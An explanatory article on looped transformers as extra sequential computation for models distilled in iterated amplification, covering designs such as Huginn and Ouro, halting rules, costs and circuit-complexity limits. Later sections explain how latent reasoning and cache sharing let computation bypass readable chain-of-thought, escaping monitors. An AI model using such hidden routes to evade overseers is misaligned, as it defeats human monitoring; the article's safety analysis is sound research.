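# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers as extra sequential computation without reasoning tokens

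## Why might a distilled model run short of sequential steps?

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, is a language model that runs some of its layers several times before it produces each piece of text. An ordinary transformer runs every layer once. Repeating layers gives a model more sequential computing steps without adding stored parameters or written reasoning. These extra steps matter in iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a much slower system made up of a person and many copies of the model. The fast model might run short of steps because, unlike the slow system, it can't take any number of them in a row, and looping is one way to give it more.

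### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A forward pass is a single run of the network, from its input to that prediction. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers (1,152 of them in Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google). A stack of layers then revises the lists. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, and a small network that works on each list separately. Each layer after the first needs the results of the layer before it, so the layers must run in order. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into the prediction.

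Much of this work happens in parallel. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a machine with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after 10 rounds, so the serial depth is 10. A calculation in which every result decides what to do next may allow no such saving. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. Under conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe, no method of reasonable size can solve such planning problems in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's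 size.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model. Gemma3-1B has 26, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open model, has 61. Every token passes through the same number of layers, whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or the flaw in a proof. A longer prompt adds a little depth because attention has to sum over more tokens, but much of that sum can be done in parallel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) calculates that, for a model that represents each token as a list of 4,000 numbers, increasing the context from one token to a billion less than doubles the depth.

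### What a chain of thought adds

A model usually gets around the limit by writing reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The software appends each new token to the input, and the next forward pass starts again at the first layer. Once the model has written that the first part of a sum is 340, every later pass can use 340 from the first layer onward.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory. Its argument is based on how information moves through a transformer, from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Later tokens can use a result from layer 40 through attention, but only from layer 41 on. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the chain of thought.

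Reasoning tokens can make the chain of sequential steps very long. A thousand of them in a 61-layer model allow up to 61,000 layer applications in sequence, compared with 61 for an immediate one-token answer. But each token carries little information back to the lower layers. Gemma3-1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits, while the top layer's output vector takes up 18,432 bits. Anything else the lower layers will need later has to go into further tokens. Because models learn to write from human text, people can usually follow the reasoning in these tokens, although Korbak and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed.

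### Iterated amplification and HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks in which people can neither show a model the right answer nor judge the answers it gives. Choosing between two designs for a public transit system is one of their examples. Training needs some signal, such as a correct label or a score. Here a person's own verdict may be far from the best one, and data on how such systems turn out in the long run take ten years to arrive. The proposal is to build the signal out of easier questions, in a cycle:

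1. An overseer, who is at first a person, receives the question of which transit design is better and asks a subquestion, for instance which design costs less in total.
2. A copy of the model answers. The overseer looks at the answer and asks something else, perhaps about the risks of each design, and another copy answers that.
3. After a set number of subquestions, the overseer combines the replies into an overall answer. This takes value judgments, such as which risks a city should accept.
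4. The developers train the model to give the overall answer from the original question alone, without the subquestions. This step is distillation: training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system.
5. The cycle starts again, with the improved model in place of the old one.

At first the model answers at random and can't help the overseer, so it learns only what the overseer can answer unaided. Once it has learned those answers, the overseer can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. To save people's time, the scheme also trains a second model to imitate the overseer's choices, and this model then produces the main model's training examples.

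Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, puts the whole cycle into one line of pseudocode, where H is the human and A is the model:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Cotra compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a network quickly proposes moves, and a slower search runs the network many times to find better ones. The network is trained to predict the moves the search will choose, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who wins, iterated amplification has no outside score, so the standard for a good answer depends only on how the overseer splits questions and combines the replies.

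Each round splits a question only once, but depth builds up across rounds because the copies that help in round five have already absorbed the splitting done in round four. The work behind an answer forms a decomposition tree, with questions passing down and answers passing up. The transit question splits into usefulness, cost and risk; cost splits into construction, maintenance and harm to the landscape; construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. If every overseer asks three subquestions and distillation is perfect, the model stands in for one person after one round, a person with three helpers after two rounds, 40 people on four levels after four rounds, and 29,524 people after ten rounds.

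Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealised human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls it "a massive tree of humans". HCH is also a fixed point. A model that matched it exactly would gain nothing from another round, because a person with access to HCH already is HCH. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, distinguishes this tree, "weak HCH", from a strong version in which the copies can also write to one another and share a memory. Zhu notes that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, although Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

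According to Hubinger, training reaches HCH only in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited training time and an infinitely large model. Assuming an infinitely large model hides the problem of limited sequential steps, because any real model has a finite number of layers.

### Why the distilled model must be fast and nearly as good

Running the tree is impractical for everyday use. In the example above, each added level roughly triples the number of calls, and Cotra points out that the amplified system already takes far more time and resources than a single copy of the model. Distillation reduces the computation to that of one call. This saves computation both for users, who receive the distilled model, and in the next round, which builds its amplified system from that model.

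Competition also creates pressure for fast answers. Zhu says Christiano's programme aims to build assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives", meaning general-purpose AI systems that nobody has made safe. In a race between companies or countries, a safe system that takes a thousand times as long to answer is likely to lose to an unsafe one. Cotra reports that Christiano hoped his systems would cost about as much to run as conventionally trained ones, and finds this reasonable because the end product is just another trained model whose weights came from an unusual procedure.

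Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the work that people want from advanced AI. Hubinger judges the performance competitiveness of iterated amplification by whether HCH, a tree of people who split questions into easier ones, can solve hard enough problems. That is the right test for an infinitely large model. A real model also has to reproduce what the tree produces within its own limited computation, and it could fail at this even if HCH could solve every problem.

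The scheme can work without perfect copying, as long as the distilled model keeps some of what amplification added. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, with the distilled model stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified system it learned from. If distillation loses the whole gain, the overseer starts the next round with the same helpers, so further rounds bring no improvement.

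### Where the steps run out

The amplified system can work in sequence, with one copy of the model starting when the previous copy has finished. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage over teams of people, who have real difficulty with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example in which a person splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which those two might interact. Work on the third part has to wait for the first two. The distilled model must produce the same overall answer in one call, which is a single forward pass if the answer is one token.

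In the ten-level tree, if the three subquestions at every point are independent, everyone on a level can work at the same time, and the longest chain runs down the tree and back up through 19 stretches of work. If each subquestion depends on the reply to the one before, the chain includes all the work in the tree, or 59,047 stretches. In each stretch, an overseer reads something and decides what to ask or answer, which would itself take a model many steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers in which to do the whole chain.

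This count overstates the problem, because the distilled model does not have to reproduce every step in the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't. The hierarchy serves only to generate training data. The trained model may learn a different method that treats the question as a whole, which is often more efficient than breaking it into parts. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly approximates the outcome of a long search in one pass. Stored knowledge can also replace some of the tree's steps. For example, an overseer needs several calls to find out what comparable rail lines cost, but a model that learned the figures during training needs none.

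A distilled model runs short of sequential steps when a question has no shortcut, or has one that training fails to find, so a large tree alone does not prove a shortage. If the conjectures about planning hold, some questions have no shortcut, and more examples or wider layers would help little with them. A wide enough network could in principle make up for missing depth by storing a table of every possible input and its answer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such a table grows exponentially with the length of the input. It is still unsettled in theory how many of the questions people would want to ask an amplified system are of this kind. The distilled model has to guess the answers to those questions, and the next round builds on its guesses.

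### Three ways to supply the missing steps

The most direct remedy is to add layers, but this is expensive and developers have done it sparingly. In the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those a model uses for any one token), so a model with twice the depth has about sixteen times the active parameters. If this pattern holds and training budgets keep growing as they have, depth will double every three to four years. A decomposition tree can grow by more than that in a single round of amplification.

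Developers have instead mostly added sequential steps by having models write tokens. A distilled model could likewise write a chain of thought before it answers, and each token would add to its serial depth. But each token also takes a full pass, so a model that wrote out the entire tree would be about as slow as the tree. A short chain of thought would be a compromise, with some of the steps in text and the rest inside the passes.

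The remaining option is to run the same layers again within one forward pass, as a looped transformer does. Each application of the repeated group is a loop, and the effective depth is the total number of layer applications, repeats included. Sixty layers run twice have the same effective depth as a 120-layer model, with half the stored parameters. The second run takes as much computation as the first, but the full lists of numbers go from one loop to the next, so no intermediate result has to pass through an 18-bit token. Multi-step computation held in a model's internal numbers rather than in text is called latent reasoning. Some other designs pass internal state from one token's forward pass to the next, so the chain of hidden steps can grow with the length of the output.

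Whether looping is enough depends on how many sequential steps a given tree needs once the model has found the available shortcuts, and on whether training can teach a network to use its extra loops. Each added loop also makes room for a longer chain of unwritten steps. A decomposition tree leaves a record of subquestions and answers, and a chain of thought leaves a text. Distillation into a single pass already discards such records, but a shallow pass has room for only a few unwritten steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues warn that latent reasoning models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for that reason.

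## How does a looped transformer work?

The basic design comes from *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single layer applied repeatedly. With a fixed number of repeats, this is a transformer whose layers all have the same weights. But because every step uses the same layer, the number of repeats can also vary between inputs, and even between tokens.

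### One layer, many steps

At each step the Universal Transformer revises the lists of numbers for all tokens at once, first through attention and then through the small network. If Hₜ stands for all the lists after step t, one step is:

Aₜ = Norm(Hₜ₋₁ + Pₜ + Attention(Hₜ₋₁ + Pₜ))

Hₜ = Norm(Aₜ + Transition(Aₜ))

Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range, and Transition is the small network. Pₜ is a fixed pattern of numbers that marks each token's position and the step number. The weights are the same at every step, so Pₜ is the layer's only direct indication of which step it is on. Dehghani and colleagues built the model for tasks such as translation, with one repeated layer to process the input and another to produce the output.

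To set the number of steps, they used adaptive computation time, a method Alex Graves devised in 2016 for an older kind of network. After each step, a small trained function reads a token's list and gives a halting probability between 0 and 1. The program adds up these probabilities and stops working on the token once the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a token gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.8 after two steps, and the third value would take it past the threshold, so the token halts at step three. The program counts only 0.2 of the third value, which brings the total to exactly 1. It then blends the lists from the three steps into the output, using 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 as weights. Because the output depends on these weights, training can adjust the halting function. A halted token keeps its list unchanged while the others continue, up to a maximum number of steps.

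On a set of simple reading tests, harder questions took more steps on average. The average was 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. But learned halting was hard to train. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), many later versions of the Universal Transformer left it out, and *PonderNet*, which introduced a successor method, called it "notably unstable".

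### A core that keeps seeing the question

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took the idea to a larger scale with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers, in three groups. Two opening layers, the prelude P, encode the input. Four middle layers, the core R, run as many times as the user likes. Two closing layers, the coda C, turn the result into a prediction. Geiping and colleagues write the whole forward pass as four equations:

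e = P(x)

s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the input text and e is its encoded form. The state s holds 5,280 numbers for each token. It starts as random noise (s₀), and each loop of the core updates it. After r loops, the coda computes p, the probabilities for the next token. The effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2 layer applications, or 132 at 32 loops. Huginn loops only its middle layers because earlier studies of ordinary transformers had found that these are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers behave differently.

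The core receives the encoded input, e, again in every loop. The model joins e to the state, making a list of 10,560 numbers per token. A trained matrix shrinks this list to 5,280 numbers, which the four core layers then process. Adding e to the state worked as well in small models, but joining them worked best in large ones.

The input has to be supplied again on every loop, and a method for finding square roots helps to explain why. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with any positive guess g, replaces it with (g + 2/g)/2, and repeats this with the result. Starting from 5, this gives 2.7, 1.720, 1.441 and 1.414. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414. The procedure is stable because the first guess soon stops mattering, but every step uses the number 2. If that number were supplied only as the first guess, its effect would disappear too, and the procedure would reach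 the same answer whatever the number was. Geiping and colleagues make this argument with gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function step by step, which also needs the data at every step. The random starting state also helps to make the model stable, because it means that training pushes the model towards a result that depends on the input alone, a property called path independence.

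The evidence for feeding the input in again at each loop and for starting from a random state is mixed. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained 730-million-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. Repeating the input helped with tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as writing code to a specification, but lowered scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. Random starting states brought no consistent benefit. Models without repeated input also trained successfully, with four loops in one layout and eight in another, so stable training doesn't require it at these loop counts. Repeating the input probably matters more for stability in a model like Huginn, which runs its core dozens of times.

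### Training with a random number of loops

Users choose the number of loops, r, when they run Huginn, so the model has to make sensible predictions after few loops as well as after many. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained it with a random r for each small batch of text. They drew τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then set r to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. The average is about 32 loops, with most draws below it and a few much larger.

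Training with many loops can take a lot of memory. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the error in its prediction to find out how each weight contributed, and it needs the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. With 60 loops, that would mean storing the results of 240 core layers. Geiping and colleagues instead used truncated backpropagation, where the model runs all r loops forwards but the backward pass covers only the last eight, so the memory needed no longer depends on r. The prelude still learns at every training step because its output e enters each of those eight loops.

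Truncation has a drawback that the paper doesn't measure. When Huginn runs 32 loops, no gradient reaches loop 5, so training can't directly adjust that loop's computation based on how it affected the answer. The early loops improve only because they share weights with the last eight. This could make it harder to imitate a decomposition tree, where a reply near the start may determine which subquestions come much later.

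A looped model doesn't always learn to use its loops. Geiping and colleagues' first large training run stalled because repeatedly mixing the tokens made the state identical for every token in the text. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. The third run succeeded after they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and rescaled the numbers before and after each part of a layer. None of these choices had made much difference at small scale.

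### Other ways to arrange the loop

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has a simpler layout. Its state goes through the whole stack of layers twice. The stack has 22 layers, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, so the effective depth is 44. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) reports that further passes brought only small gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. It also reports that adding the loop to a model already trained as an ordinary transformer worked significantly worse than training with the loop from the start. This suggests that a developer can't easily give an existing distilled model more steps by running its layers twice.

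Ouro, from a group led by researchers at ByteDance, also repeats its full stack. The larger of its two versions has 2.6 billion parameters and runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, began training with eight loops but cut the number to four after the error spiked. They suspect that small disturbances grow as backpropagation passes through the same weights many times. Unlike Huginn, Ouro has no separate prelude or coda layers, doesn't feed the input in again, and is trained to make a prediction after every loop. Huang and colleagues compared the two layouts at equal size and depth, and Huginn's scored higher on all ten benchmarks.

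Mixture-of-Recursions, which Sangmin Bae and colleagues introduced in 2025, places the repeated stack between separate first and last layers, much as Huginn does. Its distinctive part is a router, a small function trained with the rest of the model that determines how many times each token goes through the stack. The router's input is the token's current list of numbers, which reflects the surrounding text, so the same word may get one pass in one sentence and three in another.

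Besides changing how much storage a model needs, all of these designs require a looped layer to be useful every time it runs, whereas the separate layers of an ordinary deep model can each learn a different operation. For this reason, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), which tests small looped models, cautions that effective depth is only a count of layer applications, and that four layers run three times are not equivalent to twelve separate ones.

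### When to stop

The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of loops, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B. Another is to let the user choose the number, which Huginn allows because it was trained on random loop counts. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) trains a model for this more directly. Each loop receives two numbers, which give how far through the computation it is and how large a step it should take, and short runs are trained to end in nearly the same state as the full run. Geiping and colleagues had tried giving Huginn's core the loop number as an input, but found that the model then couldn't go beyond the loop counts used in training. This limit doesn't affect LoopFormer, because the user can only choose a number up to the training maximum.

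A model can also stop looping when its prediction settles. After each loop, Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn's next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop. They stopped when the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell below 0.0005. This rule needs no extra training, but the prediction can settle on a wrong answer. On a standard set of exam questions, Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the rule tracks how quickly the prediction settles rather than how difficult people would find the question.

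Ouro has a learned exit gate. After loop t the gate gives λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is therefore

p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. The user sets a threshold q, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total of p reaches q. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.1, 0.36, 0.324 and 0.216, and the running totals are 0.1, 0.46, 0.784 and 1. With q at 0.4 the model stops after two loops, and with q at 0.8 it uses all four.

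Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. In the first, they train it together with the language model to minimise

Σₜ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p),

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t, H(p) measures how evenly the stopping probabilities are spread, and β sets how much that counts. Without the second term the gate would soon choose the last loop every time. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate would favour them, they would get more of the training signal, and they would improve further. In the second stage the researchers freeze the language model and train only the gate. They measure how much each loop reduced the error, I, and give the gate the target

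w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A target near 1 means "continue". A loop that cuts the error by 0.1 gets a target of 0.99, and a loop that brings no improvement gets 0.44, so the gate learns to stop gradually and not all at once.

On exam questions, with an average of 2.5 loops, the model answered about 66% correctly after this second stage and about 64% without it. A simpler rule, which stops when the state barely changes between loops, scored within one or two points of the trained gate. Both methods use only the latest loop. If a computation needed three loops of preparation before the prediction improved at all, the gate's training targets would favour stopping before that improvement.

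Raschka describes two versions of the router in Mixture-of-Recursions. In the "token-choice" version, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes before the looping starts. In the "expert-choice" version, the router selects which tokens to process at each pass, and a token left out of one pass gets no later ones. Assigning passes at the start makes the computation easier to plan, but the assignment can't depend on anything the model computes during the loop.

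Stopping early doesn't automatically save time. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's published code runs all four loops for every token, and the gate only selects which loop's prediction to use. Saving time is difficult because servers process many users' tokens together in a batch, and these tokens may stop at different loops. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) show that removing finished tokens from a small batch barely shortens each loop, because the chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights, which takes as long for 10 tokens as for 60. They instead fill the free places with new tokens between loops. The speed-up can't exceed the maximum number of loops divided by the average number used, which is 1.6 for an Ouro model that averages 2.5 loops out of four. Their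 system achieved up to 99% of the available speed-up on Ouro and between 83% and 96% on Huginn, where the prelude and coda complicate the scheduling.

### What a second pass costs

The table compares three designs that use layers the size of Nanbeige4.2-3B's: a 22-layer stack run once, the same stack run twice, and a stack of 44 separate layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B's layers hold about 3 billion parameters in total. The comparison leaves out its token tables, which hold about another billion.

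| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer parameters stored | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Layer applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Sets of attention data kept per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Waiting time per token (approximate) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At two bytes per parameter, the looped layers' weights take up 6 gigabytes, compared with 12 for separate layers. The looped model also has half as many layer parameters to update during training. Training computation is otherwise about the same, since backpropagation goes through all 44 layer applications in either case.

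Reusing layers reduces neither the computation nor the size of the attention cache. To write a new token, a model needs data about every earlier token, and the cache stores these data to avoid recomputing them. Layer 1 produces different data on its second run because its input is different, so the looped model has to keep both sets. The Nanbeige developers tried sharing one set between the two passes. This halved the cache, but the model did consistently worse, so they went back to separate sets.

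Ouro's developers had more success keeping only the fourth loop's data while the model was writing, which cut the cache to a quarter. The score on a test of school mathematics problems barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.85, but it fell to 18.7 when they kept only the first loop's data. Sharing one loop's data across all the loops while the model was reading the prompt also lowered the score, by more than ten points.

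Memory can run short in practice. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could handle prompts of 4,096 tokens but failed at 8,192, and attributed the failure to the second pass doubling the memory that attention needs. Processing the prompt in pieces raised the limit to 11,231 tokens. Halloran ran no unlooped model for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem looping caused.

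Waiting time depends on the number of layers that have to run in order, which is 44 for both models. Having fewer weights generally doesn't make the looped model faster, because the chip generally has to load them again for each loop, and Schwethelm and colleagues count this reloading in every pass. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), waiting time and the size of an unshared cache both grow in proportion to the number of loops.

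This tradeoff is awkward for iterated amplification. The extra loops add computation and time to every call that the amplified system makes to the distilled model. Looping saves memory for weights, but each machine needs to store the weights only once. A looped model therefore takes less memory to store than a deeper ordinary model but is no faster to run.

### Loops within a token and feedback between tokens

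When a looped transformer stores separate attention data for each layer application, information moves only from earlier applications to later ones, as in an ordinary transformer. Looping alone doesn't let hidden reasoning continue from token to token, so Nanbeige4.2-3B can do at most 44 layer applications in sequence before information has to pass through a written token, however long its answer is.

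Latent feedback across tokens removes this limit. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model uses the final list of numbers from one forward pass as the input to the next, in place of a written token. Zhu and colleagues call this list a "continuous thought". The full list re-enters at the first layer, so each thought lengthens the unwritten chain by the model's whole depth. Full-bandwidth transformers also belong to this group. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes Coconut from looping because Coconut adds positions to the sequence, as a written chain of thought does, and looping does not.

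A looped model can also carry its state from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues tried starting Huginn's state for each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from random noise. The state then settled in one or two fewer loops on average, although the model had not been trained this way.

Sharing the attention cache can unintentionally open a similar route. When Ouro keeps only the cached data from its fourth loop, the first loop of the next token reads data from the previous token's last loop. Information can then pass from late layers back to early ones without going through text, and the longest possible chain of computation outside the text grows with each token. Ouro was not trained to use this route, so it may carry little reasoning in practice. But a memory-saving change can still add feedback across tokens to a looped model, and an overseer who knew only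 the number of loops would miss it.

Looped models can still write out a chain of thought. Nanbeige4.2-3B can reason in text before answering, and its developers trained it to keep that reasoning short without losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues made "Thinking" versions of Ouro by training it further on 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. In these models, every reasoning token goes through all the loops, so Nanbeige4.2-3B writes a readable token after every 44 layer applications.

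## What can repeated layers compute that a single pass cannot?

The number of loops determines how many sequential steps a model can take, but not which problems those steps can solve. Theorists study which problems transformers can solve by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which also compute mostly in parallel. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) treats this comparison as more appropriate than the older one with grammars and automata, which suits machines that read one symbol at a time.

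### Shallow circuits

A Boolean circuit passes a fixed number of input bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and the final gate outputs yes or no. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must run one after another. Because each circuit accepts only one input length, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

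The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such a family of circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. The circuits' size may grow only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). They may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these gates, a circuit can add a list of n numbers in constant depth, whereas adding them in pairs takes more rounds as the list gets longer.

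TC¹ allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, TC² in proportion to (log n)², and so on. These circuits are still shallow, since log₂ of a million is only about 20. NC is all of these classes together, and P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class lies inside the next:

TC⁰ ⊆ TC¹ ⊆ TC² ⊆ … ⊆ NC ⊆ P

Theorists widely believe that each class is larger than the one before, but this remains a conjecture. Proofs that a model can't solve some problem usually depend on it being true.

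### Why a fixed number of layers stays in TC⁰

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. They assume that, for an input of n tokens, the model computes with about log n bits of precision. Attention takes a weighted average over at most n tokens, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. The feedforward network then does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. One layer therefore corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, and 61 layers to a circuit 61 times as deep, whose depth still doesn't grow with n. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical.

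Running the layers a fixed number of times doesn't take a model beyond TC⁰ when it answers with a single token. This applies to Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro, which both have a fixed limit on their loops. In theory, looping lets a model solve new classes of problem only if the number of loops grows with the input. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that repeated layers let a model follow a changing situation through a long text for longer, but not indefinitely, because each update still has to pass up through a limited number of layers.

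### What logarithmic depth adds

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token describes one shuffle of them. A person could find the final order by starting with the first shuffle and updating the order one token at a time. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading in this way. Shallow circuits can easily recognise some regular languages, but tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest regular-language problems, and a fixed-depth transformer probably can't do it for sequences of every length.

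A model can follow the cups faster by combining shuffles, since two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. It combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and finishes 1,024 shuffles in 10 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can use this method to recognize any regular language. For an input of n tokens, their model repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and ends with nine more layers, using the same weights for every input length. For 1,024 tokens, this comes to 89 layer applications.

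Most of the eight layers keep track of the rounds. Because every loop uses the same weights, the model must compute from each token's position whether that token takes part in the current round, which involves division. It must also erase old intermediate results so they don't interfere with new ones. If each layer has its own weights, the designer can build the round number into them, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for 1,024 tokens. Sharing weights roughly doubles the number of layer applications in this construction.

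Their second problem is graph connectivity: given a rail map, can a passenger get from station s to station t? The proof doubles the length of the known routes in every loop. Let Bₜ(i, j) be true if a route of at most 2ᵗ links leads from i to j. B₀ comes straight from the map, and each loop computes

Bₜ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some station k, Bₜ(i, k) and Bₜ(k, j) are both true.

A model with 17 opening layers, two repeated layers and one closing layer can do this. For 1,024 stations, it needs 10 loops, or 38 layer applications. It also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, one for each combination of i, k and j, which is more than a billion here.

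By the same formulas, an ordinary 32-layer model can, with suitable weights, recognise a regular language on strings of up to 64 tokens and solve connectivity on graphs of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limits are 262,144 tokens and about 2.1 billion vertices. So the TC⁰ limit doesn't stop a deep ordinary model from solving these two problems at practical lengths. However, the proofs assume idealised attention, which puts all of its weight on the highest-scoring tokens.

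Adding width helps much less than adding depth. A fixed-depth model whose width grows polynomially with the input stays in TC⁰, according to another theorem in the paper. To test whether trained models follow the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences to track shuffles of five objects, and measured how far into a sequence the best models stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took 4.8 more layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the construction with separate layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model extended the length by only about seven tokens. According to the fitted curves, a 24-layer model with 512 numbers per token can follow about 313 shuffles, while a six-layer model would need hundreds of trillions of numbers per token to follow as many.

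### Blank tokens as workspace

Padding tokens carry no information, but each one gives the layers another vector to process in parallel. Looping instead adds sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If it also loops a number of times proportional to (log n)ᵈ, where n is the input length, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ.

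The first half of the proof uses the fact that every TC⁰ problem can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, using phrases such as "for most pairs of positions i and j". A formula with k variables has nᵏ possible choices of positions, and the model gives each choice its own blank token. Each layer then evaluates one more piece of the formula for all the choices at once, and attention counts how many choices make that piece true. The second half reduces every problem in TCᵈ to the problem of computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input. A padded, looped model can do this reduction itself and then evaluate the circuit level by level.

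This means a small number of loops is enough to solve several problems that probably lie outside TC⁰, such as evaluating a long Boolean formula, multiplying a long list of matrices, and checking whether a text follows a grammar with nested phrases. But *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that if numerical precision stays constant as the input grows, padded looped models reach only ACᵈ, the class of circuits with the same depth but no majority gates.

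Reasoning tokens add computational power at a different rate than repeated layers do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, on inputs of length n, a transformer can recognise all regular languages with n reasoning tokens and solve exactly the problems in P with polynomially many. In the proof, each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and attention retrieves what the machine last wrote in the relevant memory cell.

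| What the model adds | Amount for an input of length n | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | None outside TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens | nᵏ, for any fixed k | Exactly TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens and loops | nᵏ tokens and (log n)ᵈ loops | Exactly TCᵈ |
| Written tokens | log n | None outside TC⁰ |
| Written tokens | n | All regular languages and some others |
| Written tokens | nᵏ, for any fixed k | Exactly P |

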